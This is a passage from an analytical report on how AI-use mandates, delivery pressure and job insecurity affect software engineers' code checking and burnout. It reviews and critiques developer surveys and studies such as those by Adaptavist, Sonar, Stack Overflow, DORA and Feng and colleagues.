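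In *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021) tested this with German students. A student who was late alone lost 4 points, while a single shortcut lost both students 2 points. Suppose a student with an impossible deadline expects the other to be honest. If 40% of deadlines are impossible, the other student will be on time 60% of the time, so being honest loses the student 2.4 points on average, more than the 2 points lost by taking a shortcut. If 90% are impossible, being honest loses only 0.4 points on average. The two choices lose the same number of points at 50%. But if the student expects the other to take shortcuts, a shortcut is the better choice however common impossible deadlines are.

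In the first experiment, 48 students chose between the options without doing any programming. They took shortcuts on 75% of impossible deadlines when 40% of deadlines were impossible, and on 21% when 90% were. In the second, 124 students did simple web programming tasks, and the share of impossible deadlines on which they took shortcuts fell less, from 58% to 40%. Basten and colleagues conclude that time pressure helped students aim for quality. Their counts give less support to this when shortcuts are measured as a share of all tasks, which matters because customers experience every shortcut. By that measure, shortcuts fell from 30% to 19% in the first experiment but rose from 26% to 36% in the second, because students faced many more impossible deadlines and still took shortcuts on 40% of them.

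Basten and colleagues accept that making 90% of deadlines impossible might be unworkable, and say the model fits teams in close contact less well. AI may also weaken the protection engineers get when everyone is late together. If one engineer seems to meet an absurd deadline with an agent's help, colleagues who report delays will look slow.

### Fear of losing the job

People who fear losing their jobs may work harder to show their worth, or they may withdraw effort and hide problems. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Insecurity and Employee Performance* (Sverke, Låstad and colleagues, 2019) combined 106 studies covering 50,928 people. On average, those who felt less secure did their main tasks slightly worse (a correlation of −0.17) and followed safety rules slightly less (−0.18). Correlations of that size account for about 3% of the differences between workers. The results also varied so much that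 no relationship, or a positive one, is plausible in some workplaces. In studies that measured insecurity first and task performance later, the link was too weak to distinguish from zero. Some of the overall link may therefore exist because people who are doing badly have reason to worry about their jobs.

In *Safety and Insecurity* (2004), the psychologist Tahira Probst describes a laboratory experiment in which people threatened with layoffs broke more safety rules and produced lower-quality work than people whose positions were secure. According to Washington State Magazine's *Closing minds* (2009), Probst also found that workers who thought their jobs were in danger were less flexible in their thinking, although earlier studies had shown that people under such pressure can be more productive. Engineers who fear for their jobs might similarly submit more code but think of fewer ways it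 could fail.

Results outside the laboratory conflict. ABC News' *Downsizing Linked to Worker Injury* (2001) describes a study of 237 poultry-processing workers by Probst and colleagues, in which workers who feared layoffs paid less attention to safety and had more accidents and injuries. But a study of 161 glass-factory workers by Parker and colleagues found that insecure workers behaved more safely. Probst noticed that the glass company was running safety campaigns and training at the time, whereas the poultry plants expected fewer workers to maintain the old level of production. She suggested that frightened employees look for clues about what will save their jobs and do more of it.

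Probst's survey of 136 manufacturing employees supports this explanation. Job insecurity was associated with more accidents, near misses and injuries where employees thought the company cared little about safety, and these associations were weaker where they thought it cared a lot. The survey was conducted at one point in time and relied on self-reports, so it cannot show cause. The two-task model can explain the pattern, since fear raises a if engineers think shipping more will protect their jobs, and b if they think avoiding outages will.

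Fear can also lower quality by keeping people quiet. An engineer may see that a release date leaves no time for review, or that a manager's AI-generated code is unsafe, and say nothing. *Voice and silence as immediate consequences of job insecurity*, by Breevaart, Lopez Bohle and colleagues, followed 97 employees in Chile for up to five weeks. In weeks when they felt less secure, they also felt less autonomous, competent and connected to others at work, and these feelings were associated with making fewer suggestions and withholding more concerns. But the direct correlation between insecurity and suggestions was close to zero (−0.04), so the evidence that insecurity reduces suggestions depends on the indirect link through those feelings.

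*Speaking up under constraints*, a 2026 study of young construction workers, found that those who kept quiet about safety were often insecure in their jobs. But some insecure workers still spoke up when they had political skill, had control over their work and felt safe doing so. Exhaustion may matter more than insecurity alone. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, which combined 84 studies, found a correlation of 0.36 between burnout and staying silent or speaking up less.

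### When a push can help

The theoretical case for a usage mandate builds on Lütke's point that AI tools take effort to learn. Suppose an engineer needs 60 hours to learn to work well with an agent and then saves two hours a week. The engineer breaks even after 30 weeks and is more than 40 hours ahead after a year. But at a performance review 13 weeks after the training, the engineer has saved only 26 hours and is still 34 behind. An engineer who expects managers to judge mainly this quarter's output therefore has good reason to put off learning, unless the employer requires practice and sets aside time for it.

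Such a requirement can also improve quality if practice makes checking easier, for example by teaching engineers which mistakes an agent tends to make and how to test for them. In the worked example, easier checking combined with more pressure raised both output and checking from 0.67 to 1. Engineers also benefit if they share in the gain through higher pay or a lighter workload. If the manager raises the target to use up every hour saved, a rises again and checking falls.

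The requirement also has to get engineers to really practise with the tools. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study a company with a monthly quota of AI queries. They point out that a mandate may push workers past the initial effort of learning but also gives them a quota they can game. A mandate that forbids manual work can do more harm, because it removes the safest option for an engineer who is bad at spotting AI errors.

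### Predictions

These theories give five predictions about engineers and AI tools:

1. Among engineers with the same tools, those under more delivery pressure will check less. The fall will be largest in checks that managers cannot see, such as reading and understanding code, and smallest in automatic tests that block a release.
2. Usage mandates will raise recorded use more than useful work, and will harm software mainly where they require AI-written code in the product.
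3. Individual output will improve more than team results, because reviewers and maintainers will bear some of the cost. Part of that cost will appear only months later, when someone has to change the code.
4. Job insecurity will reduce checking and objections where engineers believe that speed or AI use protects their jobs. Where they believe that managers will blame them for faults, it may make them more careful.
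5. Mandates will work best when employers provide time to learn and leave deadlines alone. Output may dip at first, and engineers who are good at checking AI code will gain most.

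## Surveys of developers on pressure, checking and fear of job loss

Many surveys in 2025 and 2026 asked developers how they used AI, but few asked what their employers demanded. The most detailed answers come from a survey of 1,000 developers in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Adaptavist, which sells services for workplace software from companies such as Atlassian and GitLab, published the results in October 2026.

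### Pressure to use AI and to deliver more

To meet their organisation's expectations, 52% of developers in Adaptavist's survey used AI more often than necessary, according to *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026). In the same survey, 47% felt judged on how much they used AI rather than on the quality of their work, and 58% said AI use was becoming a formal performance metric. These answers suggest that usage mandates extend well beyond the large technology companies whose memos reached the press. They also fit the prediction that mandates raise recorded use more than useful work. But "more often than necessary" could mean anything from running agents all night without a purpose to asking a chatbot one needless question a day, and a metric that is "becoming" formal may exist only as a manager's plan.

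Even more developers, 60%, said employers were asking them to do more with fewer resources because of AI expectations. This is delivery pressure, which in theory threatens quality more than idle prompts do. However, the figure depends partly on what developers believe caused the pressure. They know when their team has shrunk or its workload has grown, but often have to guess whether AI was the reason.

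Fewer of those surveyed, 37%, feared they could lose their job if they did not use AI. The headline of Cawley (2026), in *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss*, turned this into "most". If Adaptavist had drawn its 1,000 developers at random, chance would normally move the figure by only about three percentage points, too little to make 37% a majority. Sugue's article also overstates a result in its opening sentence, according to which half of developers use AI "mainly" to show management that they are adopting it. A developer who asks an agent for help twenty times a day, but needs it only eighteen times, uses AI more than necessary but not mainly for show.

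Among developers in Adaptavist's survey who felt that their employer was forcing AI on them, 61% said AI expectations had made them more anxious about their long-term careers, compared with 54% of the whole sample. In the same group, 36% said the anxiety was hurting their work. The 54% includes the people who felt forced, so the gap between them and everyone else is wider than seven points. The figure for everyone else would be 47% if the people who felt forced made up half of the sample, and about 52% if they made up a quarter. None of the other surveys comes as close to linking a usage mandate to harm. But the anxiety may have come first, since someone who already fears AI is more likely to experience a manager's encouragement as force.

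Developers may resent AI metrics partly because they resent metrics in general. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) surveyed 24,534 developers between April and June 2025, when few employers had formal AI targets. In the weighted results, 66% did not believe, or were not sure, that their employers' metrics reflected their real contribution.

In a well-known survey of engineers, Gergely Orosz and his colleague Elin (2026) asked readers of Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, to describe in their own words how AI tools had changed their working days and what they liked least about the tools. More than 900 replied. No question mentioned mandates, deadlines or layoffs, so complaints about quotas were unprompted, and some readers who had quotas may not have mentioned them. Open questions avoid leading respondents, but they cannot produce a percentage to compare with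 Adaptavist's 52%.

*AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (Gergely Orosz, 2026) reported that leaders were more positive about AI than engineers were, so a survey that combines the two groups will tend to overstate how content engineers are. The newsletter's second article, *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026* (Gergely Orosz, 2026), described growing concern about cost and more engineers running into usage limits. Their employer or supplier was restricting their AI use while other engineers had to meet usage minimums.

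Managers are under pressure too. LeadDev surveyed 600 engineering leaders for *The engineering leadership report 2026* (2026) and found that employers were asking them to take on more technical, strategic and management work, often by working longer hours. A manager in that position has less time to review code and more reason to pass a deadline on to the team.

### Fear of losing the job

Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which had 49,009 responses from 166 countries according to ADTmag (2026), asked developers whether AI threatened their current jobs. Tech Brew reported that 64% said it did not, down from 68% in 2024. The remaining 36% includes developers who were unsure as well as those who saw a threat.

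Stack Overflow has published the full breakdown of answers from people learning to program. In both years, 15% of them saw a threat. The share who were unsure fell from 27% to 21%, and the share who saw no threat rose from 58% to 64%. In 2025, 64% of all respondents also saw no threat. Of the remaining 36%, some were probably unsure, so the share of all respondents who firmly expected AI to endanger their jobs was probably closer to 15% than to 36%.

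Stack Overflow collected those answers between 29 May and 23 June 2025, shortly after Shopify's memo but before Coinbase's chief executive described dismissing engineers and Meta announced that it would assess staff on AI. The work and AI sections of its overview of the 2026 results give no figure for the same question. The overview describes a workforce with less reason for comfort and links "innovation and uncertainty" to falling happiness at work, but this is Stack Overflow's interpretation, which respondents were not asked to confirm.

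Devographics ran a more recent open online survey, *State of Devs 2026* (2026), which 5,463 developers completed between 5 July and 5 September 2026. Devographics asked how likely they thought it was that they would have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. Of the 5,334 who answered, 26% thought it somewhat or very likely, 50% thought it somewhat or very unlikely, and the rest put the chances at about even. The question did not mention AI, so the 26% includes people worried about their health, their visa or the economy. It also covered career changes rather than job losses, and an engineer can expect to lose a job but find another in the same field.

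Nearly half of the same respondents had experienced job insecurity, but this question covered their entire working lives, including recessions long before AI coding tools. A quarter had been through a layoff at some point, and nearly one in ten had been through one in the previous nine months. The fear of losing a job had a recent basis for this last group, whatever the employer's reason for the layoff.

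The Adaptavist Group's *83% of developers are vibe coding, but call for more governance* (2026), published in June, reports an earlier survey of 240 professional developers in the US and the UK. In it, 39% worried that vibe coding could threaten their own job security. That is close to the 37% in October, but the June worry was about the spread of AI-written code, while the October worry was about personally failing to use AI. An engineer with both worries may use the tools heavily while believing that they will eventually make the job unnecessary.

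| What developers feared | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a threat to their current job | 64% saw no threat | Tech Brew on Stack Overflow, mid-2025 |
| Vibe coding as a threat to their job security | 39% worried | The Adaptavist Group, June 2026 |
| Having to change careers within five years | 26% thought it likely | Devographics, July to September 2026 |
| Losing the job for not using AI | 37% worried | Sugue on Adaptavist, October 2026 |

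These figures don't show a trend, because each survey asked different people a different question. No survey has measured a rise from 15% to 37% in a year. LeadDev's report does describe rising anxiety about job security among engineering leaders and their teams, but also reports that layoff rates were fairly stable.

Developers are also more likely to fear for their careers than to fear dismissal. In the October survey, 54% of developers said AI expectations had made them more anxious about their long-term prospects, and three in ten told Adaptavist that AI was already harming their progression, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology*. They mentioned fewer chances to learn by doing, a squeeze on mid-career developers and a "verification tax", the continuing work of checking what AI produces.

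Adaptavist found slightly more career anxiety among experienced developers (57%) than among those in mid-career (54%) or at the start of their careers (52%). These small differences may be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that juniors are the main group affected. Press coverage has nevertheless concentrated on beginners. The headline of *AI is changing what it means to be a software developer* (Hale, 2026), which appears to cover the same research, describes junior workers as scared for their long-term careers.

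People can also rank job loss as a serious danger of AI without expecting to lose their own jobs. CyberMaterial's *Web devs fear AI job displacement* (2026) describes a survey in which web developers ranked job displacement first among AI risks, ahead of military uses and security holes. In the same survey, 74% called AI tools integral to their work and 64% felt more productive.

### Distrust and skipped checks

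Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) is the best-known survey on whether developers check AI-written code. It found that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% always check it before committing it (adding it to the project's recorded history). In October 2025, Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who worked in technology, had used AI at work in the past year, and either wrote code or managed people who did.

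Sonar produced both numbers by asking people how far they agreed with a statement, on a five-point scale. Only 4% completely agreed with "I trust that AI code is functionally correct", and Sonar counted everyone else as not fully trusting it, including those who somewhat agreed. For "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", 48% completely agreed and another 27% somewhat agreed. Counting only complete agreement gives the highest possible figure for distrust and the lowest for checking.

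Counting those who only somewhat agreed, 75% of respondents said they always check, 14% disagreed and 11% were neutral. The gap is therefore smaller than Sonar's headline figures suggest, but it remains, because somebody who only somewhat agrees that they "always" check probably skips some checks. People also tend to overstate habits that their profession admires. Sonar didn't define "check", which could mean reading every line, running the tests or trying the feature once.

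Other answers in Sonar's survey help explain why developers skip checks. Thirty-eight percent of respondents said reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, while 27% said it takes less. Sixty-one percent agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Such code is tiring to check because most of it is fine and the faults are not obvious. But engineers might skip the work because they face a deadline, are bored or think the change is harmless, and Sonar's published results don't separate these reasons.

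In January 2026, BairesDev, a company that supplies developers to other businesses, asked 1,329 developers in 61 countries to name the biggest barrier to reliably validating AI output. According to its *Dev Barometer Q1 2026 Data Deck* (2026), 20% chose time pressure and delivery deadlines, twice as many as chose a lack of skills or a lack of established benchmarks. Since each person could name only one barrier, the 20% excludes anyone who considered deadlines a secondary barrier. The survey also records what developers blame, which may not be what changed their behaviour. Even so, the result directly supports the idea that delivery pressure reduces checking, at least for a substantial minority.

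A stronger test would compare how often engineers with tight and loose deadlines skip checks. Adaptavist has published a comparison by deadline for anxiety but not for code review, and Sonar measured checking but published no comparison by deadline. The two companies surveyed different people, so combining their results can't fill this gap.

Adaptavist's June survey asked about code review more directly than Sonar's did. In it, 11% of developers said they always deployed AI-generated code without human review, and 30% said they did so at least some of the time. It is unclear from the press release whether the 30% includes the 11%, so the share who ever skipped review is between 30% and 41%. Only a basic additional review process for the extra code was in place for 47% of respondents, and 14% had none. The lack of an additional process matters less if a team's ordinary review was already thorough.

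Two in five developers in the June survey did not always fully disclose how much they used AI at work, because of how others might see it or what rules might apply. In October, half of Adaptavist's larger sample was using AI more than necessary in order to meet expectations. Because some engineers hide their AI use and others inflate it, an employer that relies on staff reports or usage counts may underestimate or overestimate how much of its code needs careful review.

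Trust in AI is harder to track over time than checking, because Stack Overflow changed its question. In 2025, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, up from 31% in 2024. In 2026, respondents chose from a list of conditions under which they trusted AI. Stack Overflow (2026) announced that more than 87% had some level of trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year", but that figure combines everyone who chose a condition, including the 48% who trusted output when they could easily verify it and the 16% who trusted it only for low-risk tasks.

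A cautious engineer might have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify" in 2026 without changing their mind. Only 23% of the 2026 respondents trusted AI for many tasks, whether or not they also trusted it for important decisions. Trust may well have risen as the tools improved, but we can't measure the increase by comparing answers to these two questions.

### How many developers vibe code

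In 2025, 72% of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey said vibe coding was not part of their development work. In June 2026, Adaptavist found that 83% of its respondents were doing it. On that basis, Lagonsin (2026), in *AI vibe coding boosts output but strains oversight*, described AI-assisted coding as common across software teams. Much of the difference between the surveys comes from what the two companies meant by "vibe coding", though coding agents also spread quickly in the year between them.

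Stack Overflow let developers answer in their own words, and many answered with feeling. Yepis, who discussed the results for Stack Overflow, told Tech Brew that the term "vibe coding" may have put people off. Engineers who considered vibe coding sloppy had a reason to deny doing it, even if they did.

Adaptavist defined vibe coding as relying heavily on AI-generated code and high-level prompts, and putting speed and intuition ahead of hands-on work and deep understanding. It counted anyone who did this "in some form". The definition appears in a note at the end of the press release, and it is unclear from the release whether respondents saw it. An engineer who has an agent write a whole feature, then reads and corrects all of it, could truthfully answer yes to Adaptavist's question about vibe coding and no to Stack Overflow's.

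Sonar's survey falls between them in both date and result. In October 2025, 48% of its respondents said their team or company used AI for vibe coding, which Sonar described as creating new projects with mostly AI-generated code. This description doesn't mention skipping the step of reading the code. The question was also about the team or company, so if one colleague had built a prototype with an agent, everyone on the team could say yes.

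None of these surveys measured vibe coding in the strict sense, where the engineer never reads the code, but the answers about skipped checks give some indication of how common it is. About one developer in ten told Adaptavist that they always deployed AI-generated code without human review, and 14% told Sonar that they did not always check. This suggests that probably about a tenth of developers vibe code habitually in the strict sense, and perhaps a third do so occasionally. Both estimates are rough, because "without human review" may mean only that no colleague looked at the code, even if its author read it carefully, and some of the code will have been for prototypes that no customer would use.

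### Time saved and happiness at work

Many respondents reported benefits from AI, often the same people who reported problems. In Adaptavist's June survey, 87% said vibe coding saved them time, 74% were building more, and 71% said it made them better at their job. In Sonar's survey, 82% agreed that AI helped them code faster, and respondents estimated an average gain of 35% in personal productivity. BairesDev found that 58% thought the benefits of AI outweighed the work of prompting and checking it, while 6% thought the reverse.

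Some of this enthusiasm is clearly voluntary. Sonar found that 35% of developers used AI coding tools through personal accounts rather than employer-approved ones. Unapproved use creates security risks and doesn't raise an engineer's score on a company dashboard. People who do it presumably find the tools useful or want to practise with them, although some may also be trying to meet a deadline.

Developers were more confident that AI sped up delivery than that it improved the quality of the software. In Sonar's survey, 70% said AI had a positive effect on how quickly their team got products to market, 58% on code quality, 47% on technical debt and 39% on defect rates. Of Adaptavist's June respondents, 55% said vibe coding introduces technical debt, and 71% said it created more coordination work for their team. These answers fit the prediction that individual output will improve more than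 team results, but respondents estimated these effects rather than measuring them.

Atlassian's surveys suggest that the benefits of AI tools may have become harder to notice. For *State of Developer Experience 2025* (2025), Atlassian and the research firm Wakefield Research surveyed 3,500 developers and managers, who reported saving more time with AI but also losing more time to inefficiencies in their organisations. A year later, far fewer developers reported saving ten or more hours a week, and only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI, according to InfoQ. Employers may have filled the saved hours with new work, or people may have grown used to the tools and stopped counting the time they save.

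Adaptavist's two surveys gave conflicting results on enjoyment. In June, 74% said vibe coding made their work more enjoyable. In October, 40% of respondents, and 52% of women, said AI was making software development less enjoyable, so at most 60% of respondents could have found it more enjoyable. The June questions were about a way of coding that most respondents had taken up, whereas the October survey covered AI expectations at work and included three more countries. In October, 85% also said that having time to solve problems properly, without constant deadlines, was critical to a good working experience.

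Satisfaction with AI and with work also diverged in other surveys. Sonar found in October 2025 that 54% of its respondents were more satisfied with their job as a result of AI. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey asked about happiness at work without tying it to AI, and more respondents were unhappy than happy. Of the 18,876 who answered, 22% were happy, down from 25% in 2025, and 45% chose an intermediate option labelled "complacent", according to Stack Overflow's *Developer experience*.

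Developers' attitudes to AI hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. In Stack Overflow's surveys, 72% of respondents were favourable in 2024, 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. Unfavourable views rose from 6% in 2024 to 20% in 2025 and about 21% in 2026. Among daily users in 2026, 71% were favourable, but daily use may not have caused the approval, since people who like a tool are more likely to use it every day. Opinion was more divided in the State of Devs survey, whose summary reports 49% positive about AI and 42% negative, although the counts in its chart come to 50% and 39%.

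### Samples, wording and sponsors

None of these surveys sampled developers at random. Stack Overflow and Devographics relied on volunteers, who are more likely to have strong views than colleagues who ignore the invitation. Fewer than half of Stack Overflow's 30,903 respondents answered its 2026 question on attitudes to AI, and those who quit the survey before reaching it may have cared less about the subject. The mix of volunteers can also change from year to year. The share of Stack Overflow respondents who worked alone rose from about 4% to 10% in 2026. Stack Overflow sees this as a possible sign that AI agents help people to set up on their own, but a change in who volunteered could also explain the rise, as well as a three-point fall in happiness.

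*Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026) explains that Sonar recruited partly from its own user community. People who follow Sonar probably care more than average about checking code, so the true share who always check may be below 48%. Sonar also excluded anyone who was out of work or had not used AI at work in the past year. This left out engineers who refused to use AI or lost their jobs for refusing, the people best able to describe the consequences of a mandate.

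Adaptavist used Attest, an online survey company, for its June survey. With 240 respondents, the 30% figure for sometimes skipping review would have a margin of error of about six percentage points even in a random sample. Sugue's account of the October survey omits the exact questions and how Adaptavist found its 1,000 developers. The wording matters because people tend to agree with statements they are given. More developers would agree with "I use AI more than I need to because my employer expects it" than would give that reason in answer to an open question about why they last used AI. The same applies to favourable statements, such as a claim that vibe coding makes a developer better at the job.

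Most of the surveys' sponsors sell something that the results make more attractive. Sonar's report ends with a chapter presenting SonarQube, the company's code-checking software, as an essential layer for AI code. Adaptavist sells services for project management tools, and its June press release goes from describing the extra coordination caused by vibe coding to reporting that 73% now value such tools more. In October its DevOps lead, Matt Saunders, urged companies to measure the outcomes of AI instead of its adoption and warned of "an exodus, one KPI at a time". The survey's published figures do not show how many developers were about to resign. Stack Overflow, which sells companies access to verified technical knowledge, reported that 93% of respondents considered it important for AI answers to cite sources.

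A survey sponsor's commercial interest gives less reason to doubt results that are awkward for the sponsor. Atlassian, which sells AI features to developers, reported a steep fall in the time developers said AI saved them. Adaptavist, which helps companies introduce new software, reported that 41% of its October respondents would remove AI agents from the workforce if they could. Its finding that many developers use AI to satisfy their employers also agrees with accounts given outside surveys by engineers at Microsoft and Amazon, who described inventing work for the tools. The evidence for this behaviour is much stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 52%.

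## Studies of burnout and workload

Burnout is lasting exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of ineffectiveness that come from work. It is more serious than resenting AI targets or worrying about the future, since an engineer can do either and still cope with the work. Burnout can affect software as well as health, because burned-out employees are more likely to keep quiet about problems. Few studies have measured burnout among developers who use AI, and the two most detailed seem to disagree about whether AI is related to it.

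### The job demands-resources model

Researchers often study burnout with the job demands-resources model, which Evangelia Demerouti, Arnold Bakker and colleagues published in 2001. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as a heavy workload, pressure from managers or uncertainty. Resources are the parts that help people do the work or develop in it, such as training, support and control over how they do their job. According to the model, burnout rises with demands and falls with resources. Resources can also reduce the harm that demands do, so a tight deadline should do less harm to an engineer who can decide which features to leave out.

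Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026) argue in *At What Cost?* that an AI coding tool is a resource when it takes over routine coding, and a demand when developers have to check and correct its output, a task employers rarely count as work. They also draw on older research showing that employers tend to raise their standards when technology makes people more efficient.

Suppose a feature used to take an engineer eight hours. With an agent, it takes three hours of prompting and editing and two hours of checking, which saves three hours. If the manager then asks for two features in a day, the engineer has ten hours of work. The job is more demanding than before, even though the tool saves time on each feature.

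### A survey of 442 developers

In *From Gains to Strains*, Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2026) used the model to study burnout among 442 software professionals. They first released the paper in October 2025 and presented it at a software engineering conference the following April. Of the participants, 81% had worked in the industry for at least six years, and 57% worked for organisations with 250 or more employees.

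Participants rated four statements about organisational pressure, including that management expected them to use AI and that their appraisals depended on how well they used it. These mostly describe usage mandates. Another four covered workload, such as having more work than they could do well, which is closer to delivery pressure. Feng and colleagues combined the two sets into a single measure of job demands. They measured burnout with four statements about exhaustion, loss of interest, job security and whether the workload was manageable.

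| Part of the model | What participants rated | Coefficient for burnout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job demands | Eight statements on organisational pressure and workload | 0.398 | 0.313 to 0.483 |
| Job resources | Three questions on autonomy and one statement on time, training and resources for learning AI | −0.360 | −0.445 to −0.278 |
| View of AI | One statement on feeling positive about using AI | −0.246 | −0.334 to −0.148 |

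These numbers are standardised path coefficients. Each is the expected difference in burnout, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation on that factor but are alike on the other two. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, a developer one standard deviation above average on demands faces heavier demands than about 84% of developers. If that developer has average resources and an average view of AI, their expected burnout score is 0.398 standard deviations above average, higher than about 65% of developers' scores.

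If the same developer also has resources one standard deviation above average, the two coefficients nearly cancel out, and expected burnout is 0.038 above average. Feng and colleagues estimated separate links for demands and resources, and did not report a test of whether demands do less harm to people with more autonomy or training, so this result does not show that resources act as a buffer.

Together, the three factors account for 40% of the differences in burnout between participants, which is a fairly strong result for a survey about health at work. Everything else, including family life, illness and how people get on with their manager, accounts for the other 60%.

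Workload contributed more to the demands measure than organisational pressure did. The separate contribution of organisational pressure was uncertain (p = 0.064, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold). The study therefore gives better evidence that burnout is linked to too much work than to being told to use AI. But a mandate could still cause burnout by creating extra work, and most of that effect would appear under workload in the model.

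Larger firms put more pressure on developers to use AI. Feng and colleagues sorted employers into four sizes, from fewer than 50 staff to 5,000 or more. With each step up in size, reported pressure rose by 0.41 points on a five-point scale and autonomy fell by 0.13. Between the smallest and largest employers, the difference is about 1.2 points in pressure and 0.4 in autonomy. But developers at larger firms also had more time and training for learning AI, and their reported workload and burnout were not detectably higher. Either the pressure to use AI did little harm by itself, or the training offset the harm.

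The written comments also suggest that expectations matter more than the tools. One participant wrote that "the tools are fine, what they've done to leadership expectations is absolutely awful". Another had to use AI even when it wasn't needed, so that managers had a figure to report. A third, whose employer had not interfered with the choice of tools or changed the expected output, described AI use as optional. Of the answers about how employers helped participants learn AI, 30% mentioned internal training and 22% mentioned a lack of meaningful support.

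### Problems with the measurements

Feng and colleagues conclude that adopting AI heightens burnout by increasing job demands, but their model cannot show this because it does not include AI use. They asked participants how often they used AI but did not test whether heavier users had more work or were more burned out. The workload statements they quote do not mention AI either, so a developer whose team lost two people for reasons unrelated to AI could score as high as one whose manager shortened deadlines because of an AI agent.

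The measures of demands and burnout also overlap, which accounts for part of the 0.398. Someone with too much work will probably agree that they have more than they can do well, which counts as a demand, and disagree that their workload is manageable, which counts as burnout.

The statement about job security causes a different problem because it makes insecurity part of the burnout score. It covers whether participants feel secure in their job and confident about their future at the company. If an employer announces that AI will replace a third of its engineers, the engineers' burnout scores will rise even if nobody is more exhausted or cynical. The item's fit with the burnout measure fell below Feng and colleagues' preferred standard, but they kept it because removing it did not make the measure more reliable. The study therefore cannot show whether job insecurity causes burnout.

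All the answers came from one questionnaire at one point in time. An exhausted developer may judge the same workload more harshly or lose patience with AI tools, so burnout could influence some of the factors that the model treats as its causes. Feng and colleagues accept that they found associations, not effects, although their conclusion uses causal language.

They recruited mainly through 56 open-source communities, whose members write software that anyone may read and reuse. Some of these communities belong to companies such as Microsoft and Google. Men made up 90% of the sample. People who contribute to open-source projects may enjoy programming more than most engineers do, and may be more annoyed when a tool takes it over. The sample's average level of burnout is therefore weak evidence about the whole profession, although the link between workload and burnout is more likely to hold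 elsewhere.

### DORA's survey of AI adoption

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a much larger survey, found no link between AI adoption and burnout. DORA, a Google research programme, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025 and conducted 78 in-depth interviews. It measured adoption by asking how much people relied on AI, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it to solve problems. It then compared people with higher and lower adoption who were otherwise similar in personal traits, working environment and processes.

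DORA respondents with higher AI adoption felt more effective and spent more of their time on work they considered valuable, but they were about as burned out as those with lower adoption. DORA's burnout questions covered feeling burned out, cynicism, ineffectiveness and harm to life outside work, but not workload or job security, so this measure avoids the overlaps in the study by Feng and colleagues.

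Respondents with higher AI adoption reported less stable software, as measured by their change failure rate and the percentage of releases that were unplanned fixes for bugs users had noticed. The association was modest, at no more than about 0.2 standard deviations on DORA's chart, and both measures were respondents' estimates rather than counts. DORA had also found the association in 2024, when it estimated that a 25% increase in adoption was associated with 7.2% more instability. Higher adoption was associated with slightly slower delivery in 2024 and faster delivery in 2025, but with more instability in both years.

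Of the same respondents, 59% thought AI had improved their code quality and 10% thought it had made it worse. One explanation DORA suggests is that even good code can cause trouble when people release it in batches too large to review properly. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, blamed priorities, telling TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and that "stability kind of comes second". This is his interpretation, since DORA's adoption measure does not show how much pressure respondents were under.

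Unstable software may cause burnout, for example when engineers have to repair a live system at night. DORA found that instability was associated with more burnout, and that AI adoption did not weaken this association. AI could therefore add to burnout by making software less stable, though the increase could be too small to notice in the overall comparison. For illustration, if adoption raised instability by 0.15 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of instability raised burnout by 0.2 standard deviations, burnout would rise by 0.03 standard deviations.

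DORA also sorted respondents into seven team profiles. The three with high burnout contained 38% of respondents. In one of them, the software was stable, but inefficient processes took up people's effort. Another 20% of respondents belonged to teams that delivered quickly and reliably with little burnout. Teams can deliver quickly without exhausting people, although being fast because systems work well is different from working to deadlines that a manager has halved.

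In DORA's mid-2025 survey, 61% of respondents had never used AI in agent mode. By mid-2026, most professional developers in the JetBrains survey used coding agents daily. The lack of a link between AI use and burnout in DORA's survey therefore applies mainly to chat and code completion, and may not hold for engineers who spend the day checking what agents have written.

### Why adoption and pressure give different answers

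Both results could be right, because Feng and colleagues studied the demands on developers, while DORA studied AI adoption. Suppose AI lowers burnout by 0.2 standard deviations for engineers whose deadlines stay the same, and raises it by 0.2 for those whose managers shorten the deadlines. If the two groups are equally large, a survey of AI adoption will find an average effect of zero, even though the tools helped one group and the shorter deadlines harmed the other.

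Comparing similar people can also hide pressure that affects everyone. If a company requires all its engineers to use AI and cuts every schedule by a third, those who barely use the tools face the same deadlines as those who use them constantly. Burnout could rise equally in both groups, and comparing them would then show no difference.

DORA's measure of adoption includes trust, which probably also hides some strain. An engineer who uses AI all day because of a mandate but distrusts its output will get a lower adoption score than an equally heavy user who trusts it. Feng and colleagues found less burnout among developers with a favourable view of AI, so people who score high on DORA's measure may be less burned out partly because they like the tools.

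Feng and colleagues counted an employer's expectation that staff use AI as a demand, whereas DORA included it in a measure of whether the employer has a "clear and communicated AI stance", along with support for experiments and clear rules about which tools are allowed. Where this measure was high, AI adoption was associated with larger gains in personal effectiveness and with less friction (obstacles and unnecessary manual work). DORA did not list lower burnout among the benefits. Because DORA combined expectations with support and clarity, its results do not show that a mandate alone would help.

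Neither survey tested whether AI leads managers to increase workloads, but DORA's interviews suggest that it sometimes does. One interviewee said stakeholders now expected more work sooner and projects were "on a shorter time crunch". DORA suggests higher expectations may use up the capacity people gain from AI, leaving the balance between demands and resources unchanged. Developers' complaints to Adaptavist about having to do more with less also support this explanation, but no study has followed the same engineers before and after a change in their targets.

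### Rising burnout and more reviewing in 2026

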